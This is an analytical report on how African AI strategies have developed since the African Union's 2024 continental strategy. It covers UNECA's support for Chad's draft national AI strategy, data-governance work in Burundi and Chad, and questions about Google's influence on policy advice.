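The most prominent meeting was the high-level policy dialogue in Addis Ababa in May 2025, which drew participants from more than 40 African countries. In their communiqué, they declared AI a strategic priority for the continent and committed to developing infrastructure, data, computing power and skills together. The African Union's press release on the event includes no funding figure or deadline for this. The African Union had already asked governments in the strategy to declare AI a national priority, so the communiqué added political support but little else. The organisers promised another dialogue during the African Union's summit in February 2026, but it is unclear whether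 it took place.

Some training has taken place. In August 2025 IT-Online reported on a five-day workshop in Lusaka, Zambia, where officials from member states learned to use AI for monitoring and reporting on Agenda 2063. The AU Commission organised it with the African Capacity Building Foundation, and the African Development Bank provided money and technical help. The workshop was the fifth in a yearly series, so it may have more to do with Agenda 2063 than with the AI strategy.

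Monitoring of the strategy seems to have made little progress. The strategy promised an index of how ready each country is for AI and a web dashboard to show progress across the continent. In 2025 AUDA-NEPAD proposed an index and a dashboard, apparently as new projects. In May 2026 the OECD's online policy database still described the strategy's index as planned, though this is weak evidence because the database entry mostly summarises the 2024 text. If the index is not ready soon, the reviewers in 2027 will have no common measure of what has changed since 2025.

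The strategy does not seem to have become the main reference for African AI policy either. At a meeting of UN and African Union leaders in New York in November 2025, participants discussed how to make Africa a leading player in the digital economy. According to UNECA's report on UN support, they thought two initiatives would help, an AI initiative of the G20 group of large economies and the African Union's older digital transformation strategy. The report does not name the continental AI strategy.

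The most visible results of the first phase are national AI strategies. In mid-2024 the drafters counted six countries with a separate AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. By June 2026 over a dozen had adopted AI policies "of some sort or another", according to allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). The second count may be looser than the first, but the number has clearly grown. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Community's ministers also had a draft AI strategy before them in November 2026.

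It is hard to say how much of this is due to the African Union. Williams (2026), in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*, presents the three countries' plans as national action on the continental strategy. But Rwanda already had an AI policy in 2023, a year before the continental strategy. Kenya's plan for 2025–2030 includes data centres, computing platforms and local datasets, which are close to what the strategy's drafters asked for. It also includes a target of more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027, but the fibre programme had already connected all 47 counties in two earlier phases, so Kenya would probably have continued it without the continental strategy.

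Most African countries still have no national AI strategy, and those with one have trouble putting it into practice, as the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* found after a workshop in Nairobi with senior officials from 12 countries.

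## How has UNECA helped countries write their own AI strategies?

The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy lists six African countries that had a separate AI strategy in mid-2024. Just over a year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, counted fifteen national AI strategies and policies. Different ways of counting may explain part of the increase. For example, an OECD list from April 2026 dates Tunisia's strategy to 2022, but Tunisia is not among the six countries in the continental strategy.

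The number of strategies in late 2026 is probably somewhat higher than fifteen, but it depends on whether a strategy counts before it is formally adopted. Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications unveiled one in July 2025, according to the OECD database entry *Cameroon’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (SNIA)* (2026). The news site iAfrica reported that Burundi held a national workshop in April 2026 to approve one. Neither event necessarily means that the strategy was formally adopted.

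In the foreword to the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), Amani Abou-Zeid, then the union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, urged countries to speed up its "domestication" through national strategies. To write one, a government has to find out what laws, data and skills it already has, consult people, choose priorities and draft a text. Officials and other interested parties then usually review the draft at a validation workshop. A validated strategy remains a draft until the government adopts it. Even after adoption, it is usually what Carnegie calls soft law, guidance that no court enforces.

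### Chad's draft for 2027–2035

Chad is the only country where clear public evidence shows that UNECA led the work on a national AI strategy. UNECA spent several months on consultations and technical work with the telecommunications ministry and a National Committee, according to its *Chad moves towards adopting its national artificial intelligence strategy* (2026). The draft covers 2027–2035, so it would end five years after the continental strategy.

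In October 2026, participants at a workshop in the capital, N'Djamena, reviewed the draft. The ministry's inspector general praised UNECA for its "key role in developing and finalising the document". The quote comes from UNECA's own report, but it is still much stronger evidence than anything public about UNECA's part in the continental text. Mactar Seck, whom the AU Commission had credited with contributing to the continental text, spoke for UNECA.

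It is less clear who else had a say. UNECA lists government representatives, members of the drafting committee, experts and partners at the workshop. The "experts and partners" may have included companies and civil society groups. Both took part in a related project, Chad's national data governance strategy. UNECA's *Chad validates National Data Governance Strategy* (2026) reports that 50 people from government, regulators, business, universities, civil society and development organisations reviewed that strategy at a workshop in N'Djamena on 7 October.

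Chad's draft AI strategy has five priority sectors: agriculture, public administration, security and defence, education, and health. Agriculture, education and health are also the continental strategy's first priorities, and public administration corresponds to its action area on public services. Climate change, another continental priority, is not one of the five, although farming projects could cover some of it.

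Security and defence is Chad's main addition. This is not surprising, since Chad has fought armed groups around Lake Chad for years and borders Sudan, where a civil war began in 2023. But the continental strategy presents military AI mainly as a danger. UNECA reports that Chad's draft provides for ethical and regulatory governance. It is unclear whether this includes limits on how the army and police may use AI. Tools that select targets or identify protesters need much stricter rules than tools that protect government networks from hackers.

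The October workshop was a "pre-validation" meeting, so a full validation workshop should come next, and then adoption by the government. Neither seems to have happened by early December 2026.

Chad also has to fund its AI strategy. The inspector general said that the strategy's results mattered, not "the number of its pages", and that the government now had to mobilise resources. Ecofin Agency's *Chad Names Haliki Choua Mahamat Telecoms, Digital Minister* (2026) reports that the government already has a wider digital plan, Tchad Connexion 2030, which envisages investment of about $1.5 billion. That plan could pay for some of the networks that AI needs, but no budget for the AI strategy itself seems to be public.

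Seck said that by 2035 AI should help "every Chadian, in a language they understand", to get health care, information and public services. Only 13.2% of people in Chad were online in 2025 (Njoya, 2025, *Chad Steps Up Rollout of ‘Tchad Connexion 2030’ in Talks With Huawei*). Some AI services could reach people who are offline through clinic staff or ordinary phone calls, but the goal looks very ambitious for eight years.

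Chad has an office that could carry out the strategy. We Are Tech Africa's *Chad names Zara Ahmed Sedick to head newly created AI Directorate* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the ministry appointed Sedick, a telecommunications engineer, to head a new AI directorate. Boukar Michel, the minister behind that restructuring, left the post in a reshuffle in April 2026. The directorate's part in drafting the strategy is unclear.

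### Gabon and other countries

UNECA did much less in Gabon. In December 2023 the Gabonese government and UNESCO began assessing the country's readiness for AI, using UNESCO's method. Gabon also gained a national technical committee at that time to coordinate work on AI and draw up a strategy.

A year later, UNECA's office for Central Africa and Gabon's government arranged a workshop in Libreville for 5–6 December 2024 on the opportunities and challenges of AI in Africa. UNECA's *ECA and Gabon explore accelerating economic diversification through AI* (2024), published a week beforehand, reported that the organisers expected about 100 experts from Gabon and the region. The agenda covered economic and social effects, ethics, education and investment. UNECA presented the event as a continuation of the government's own initiatives. The workshop may have given the national committee ideas, but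 it was not a drafting session.

Whitehead (2026) reports in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* that officials and development partners have reviewed a draft. The article is tagged "UNDP" (United Nations Development Programme), so UNDP was probably one of the partners. There is no similar sign that UNECA was involved.

Several other governments have turned to different organisations:

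- Djibouti is working with UNESCO and ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, according to TechAfrica News' *Djibouti Develops National AI Strategy with UN Support* (2026).
- Libya also chose ESCWA, whose advisers joined a workshop in Tripoli by video in October 2025, as the Libya Herald's *General Information Authority organizes workshop to prepare a national strategy* (2025) reports.
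- Sierra Leone began work with the World Bank in May 2026, according to Premier Media's *Sierra Leone Advances National AI Strategy to Support Digital Expansion* (2026).

Several Arab countries in Africa also belong to ESCWA, so they can choose between two UN regional commissions. Countries have many possible advisers on AI strategies, and UNECA does not seem to be the most common choice.

UNECA also seems to have started this work late. The technology section of the United Nations summary of UNECA's work in 2024–2025 mentions no national AI strategies. This makes it unlikely that UNECA had already led a project like the one in Chad, though it is no evidence against the Chad project itself, which probably began after that period.

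### Data strategies and the research centre in Congo

UNECA has a longer record in data governance, the rules for how public bodies collect, protect and share data. These rules matter for AI because, for example, a health ministry that wants to train a system on patient records has to know who may use them and for what. But a data strategy does not establish when a hospital may rely on the system or who is responsible for its mistakes.

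Most of this work is part of an initiative called Data Governance in Africa, which helps countries apply the African Union's Data Policy Framework. UNECA's partners in the initiative are the AU Commission, AUDA-NEPAD, the European Union and the German development agency GIZ.

Burundi validated its data strategy in November 2025, and UNECA's *Burundi Validates National Data Governance Strategy* (2025) describes the process. The team first consulted ministries, regulators, companies, universities and civil society. It then assessed the country's strengths and weaknesses and presented the findings to the same groups for correction. More than 60 delegates attended the validation workshop. UNECA co-led the process, gave technical advice and helped train almost 50 people that week. A national committee and a three-year action plan were to follow.

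In Chad, UNECA and its partners followed a similar process, from a three-day assessment in May 2026 to the workshop in October. Chad's strategy has seven pillars, covering the same subjects in the same order as Burundi's, from governance and law to the data economy. UNECA described Burundi's strategy as tailored to the needs of Burundians, while Seck called the process there a "blueprint" for other states. Both can be true if the details under each heading differ. A common outline makes sense for countries applying the same continental framework, and it saves small ministries time. But it may lead officials to fill in headings instead of asking which problems are most urgent in their own country.

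UNECA's *The blueprint for a digital sovereign nation* (2026) reports on a workshop held in Tanzania in March 2026 to validate a third data strategy. UNECA has also helped Mozambique with data governance. Mozambique's draft AI strategy is a separate document. According to ITWeb Africa's *Mozambique unveils national AI strategy*, the head of the country's technology institute presented it at a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

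In Burundi, UNECA co-led the work on the data strategy, but it is unclear who helped with the AI strategy. Francine Inarukundo of the finance ministry had a leading role at the validation workshops for both strategies, which were held less than six months apart.

UNECA's oldest large AI project is the African Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, at a university in Kintélé, near Brazzaville in the Republic of Congo. At a three-day workshop in November 2021, experts reviewed the centre's founding strategy, online course materials and a draft curriculum for a master's degree in AI and data science. UNECA's *ECA concludes a validation workshop on Artificial Intelligence Center in Congo Brazzaville* (2021) also reports that they agreed on procedures for constructing a building. In the same release, UNECA called for a "comprehensive continental blueprint" to guide Africa's AI strategy, almost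 three years before the African Union adopted one.

Congo's prime minister and UNECA opened the centre on 24 February 2022. It had support from UNESCO, the ITU, the UN's industrial development agency and the Jack Ma Foundation, a Chinese charity. More than two years later, UNECA's website still mostly described what the centre "will" do or "aims" to do, and gave no figures for graduates, research papers or products. The centre could help Congo write an AI strategy by training people who understand the technology, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

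### Google's part in policy advice

On 19 February 2024 UNECA and Google signed a memorandum of understanding that covers research on AI policy, digital skills, start-ups and cybersecurity. According to UNECA's *ECA and Google Sign Agreement to Foster and Accelerate Digital Transformation* (2024), the partnership is based on the African Union's digital transformation strategy and Google's Digital Sprinters Framework. On its AI web page, UNECA says the research should give policy-makers and regulators best practices, "policy blueprints, and regulatory frameworks" for AI and cloud computing.

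In May 2025 the partners announced a course of similar scope, called AI Sprinters, for members of parliament and ministry officials. It covers the basics of AI and cloud computing, how to assess a country's readiness, and how to write responsible AI policies. UNECA's *ECA and Google partner to unlock Africa's AI potential* (2025) also describes the course as a way to overcome barriers to using AI and cloud services, including "lack of regulatory clarity".

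UNECA says in *ECA and Google deepen strategic collaboration* (2025) that its partnership with Google, through "shared AI policy-making advocacy", contributed directly to common African positions. One of its examples is the Cotonou Declaration of 2025, part of Africa's review of progress since the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. This means that a company helped to shape what African governments asked for, which is a striking thing for a UN body to report with approval.

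Google is also linked to the work in Chad. At the data governance meetings of May 2026, officials learned about the Government AI Campus, a free online learning platform, and took part in an assessment of their readiness for AI. *Chad joins Africa’s unified data governance and AI readiness movement* (UNECA, 2026) describes both as part of UNECA's partnership with Google. BusinessDay, reporting on the platform's launch in Nigeria, describes the campus as a project that Google backs and runs with Apolitical, a training company for public servants. Some of the same officials may have attended both the May meetings and the workshop on Chad's AI strategy, held less than five months later, but there is no evidence that Google influenced the draft strategy.

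Google has a commercial interest in AI strategies because it sells cloud computing and AI services, and the strategies affect what governments buy, where they store data and what companies have to disclose. An accurate course can still spend more time on adopting AI than on restricting it or buying from local suppliers. Google's representative in the partnership, Doron Avni, is its vice-president for government affairs and public policy in emerging markets, a job that normally includes lobbying.

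Google.org, Google's charitable arm, has also funded the partnership. *Supporting Africa's public data infrastructure for the AI Age* (Avni and Ramaswami, 2025) announced $750,000 for UNECA to combine African statistics on subjects such as trade and food security. The new platform will use Google's Data Commons technology. Because the data are public, the risk to privacy is fairly small, but statistical offices could come to depend on one company's system. Google also intends to support regional standards for ethical data sharing, a subject in which it has commercial interests. It announced the grant alongside its own guide for African governments on AI skills policy, according to *Google unveils AI skilling blueprint for African governments* (Nairametrics, 2025).

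UNECA and Google present this as a way to give Africans more control. Claver Gatete, UNECA's Executive Secretary, said data and tools would help African institutions make their own strategic choices. Avni said Google wanted Africans to build AI as well as use it. Their argument has some merit, because many ministries have little money for training and Google's engineers know the technology well. Officials who understand cloud contracts may also negotiate better ones with Google. But neither Gatete nor Avni addressed the conflict of interest in these remarks. UNECA could reduce it by publishing the policy blueprints and course materials, and by having competition lawyers or consumer groups teach part of the course.

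### Evidence from outside UNECA

Most public information about UNECA's work in these countries comes from its own press releases. These are good evidence that a meeting took place and, usually, of who attended, but much weaker evidence that a strategy is good or is being carried out, because UNECA usually publishes them on the day of the meeting or soon after and has an incentive to describe its work positively.

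There does not seem to be an independent evaluation of UNECA's help with AI strategies, or an adopted AI strategy whose development it clearly led. It is too early to fault UNECA for this in Chad, where the draft had its first workshop only in October 2026. Burundi's data strategy is a year old, so its national committee and action plan should exist by now, but there is no public sign of either. The lack of published results is more worrying for the Congolese centre, which has had almost five years to produce them.

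Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) reports that only a few African governments have AI budgets that cover several years. Most depend on donors or on general technology budgets, which officials can easily divert. Most strategies also lack indicators of progress, and governments rarely turn their ethical commitments into binding rules. Chad can still avoid the funding and measurement problems by adding a budget and a few measurable targets before it adopts its strategy.
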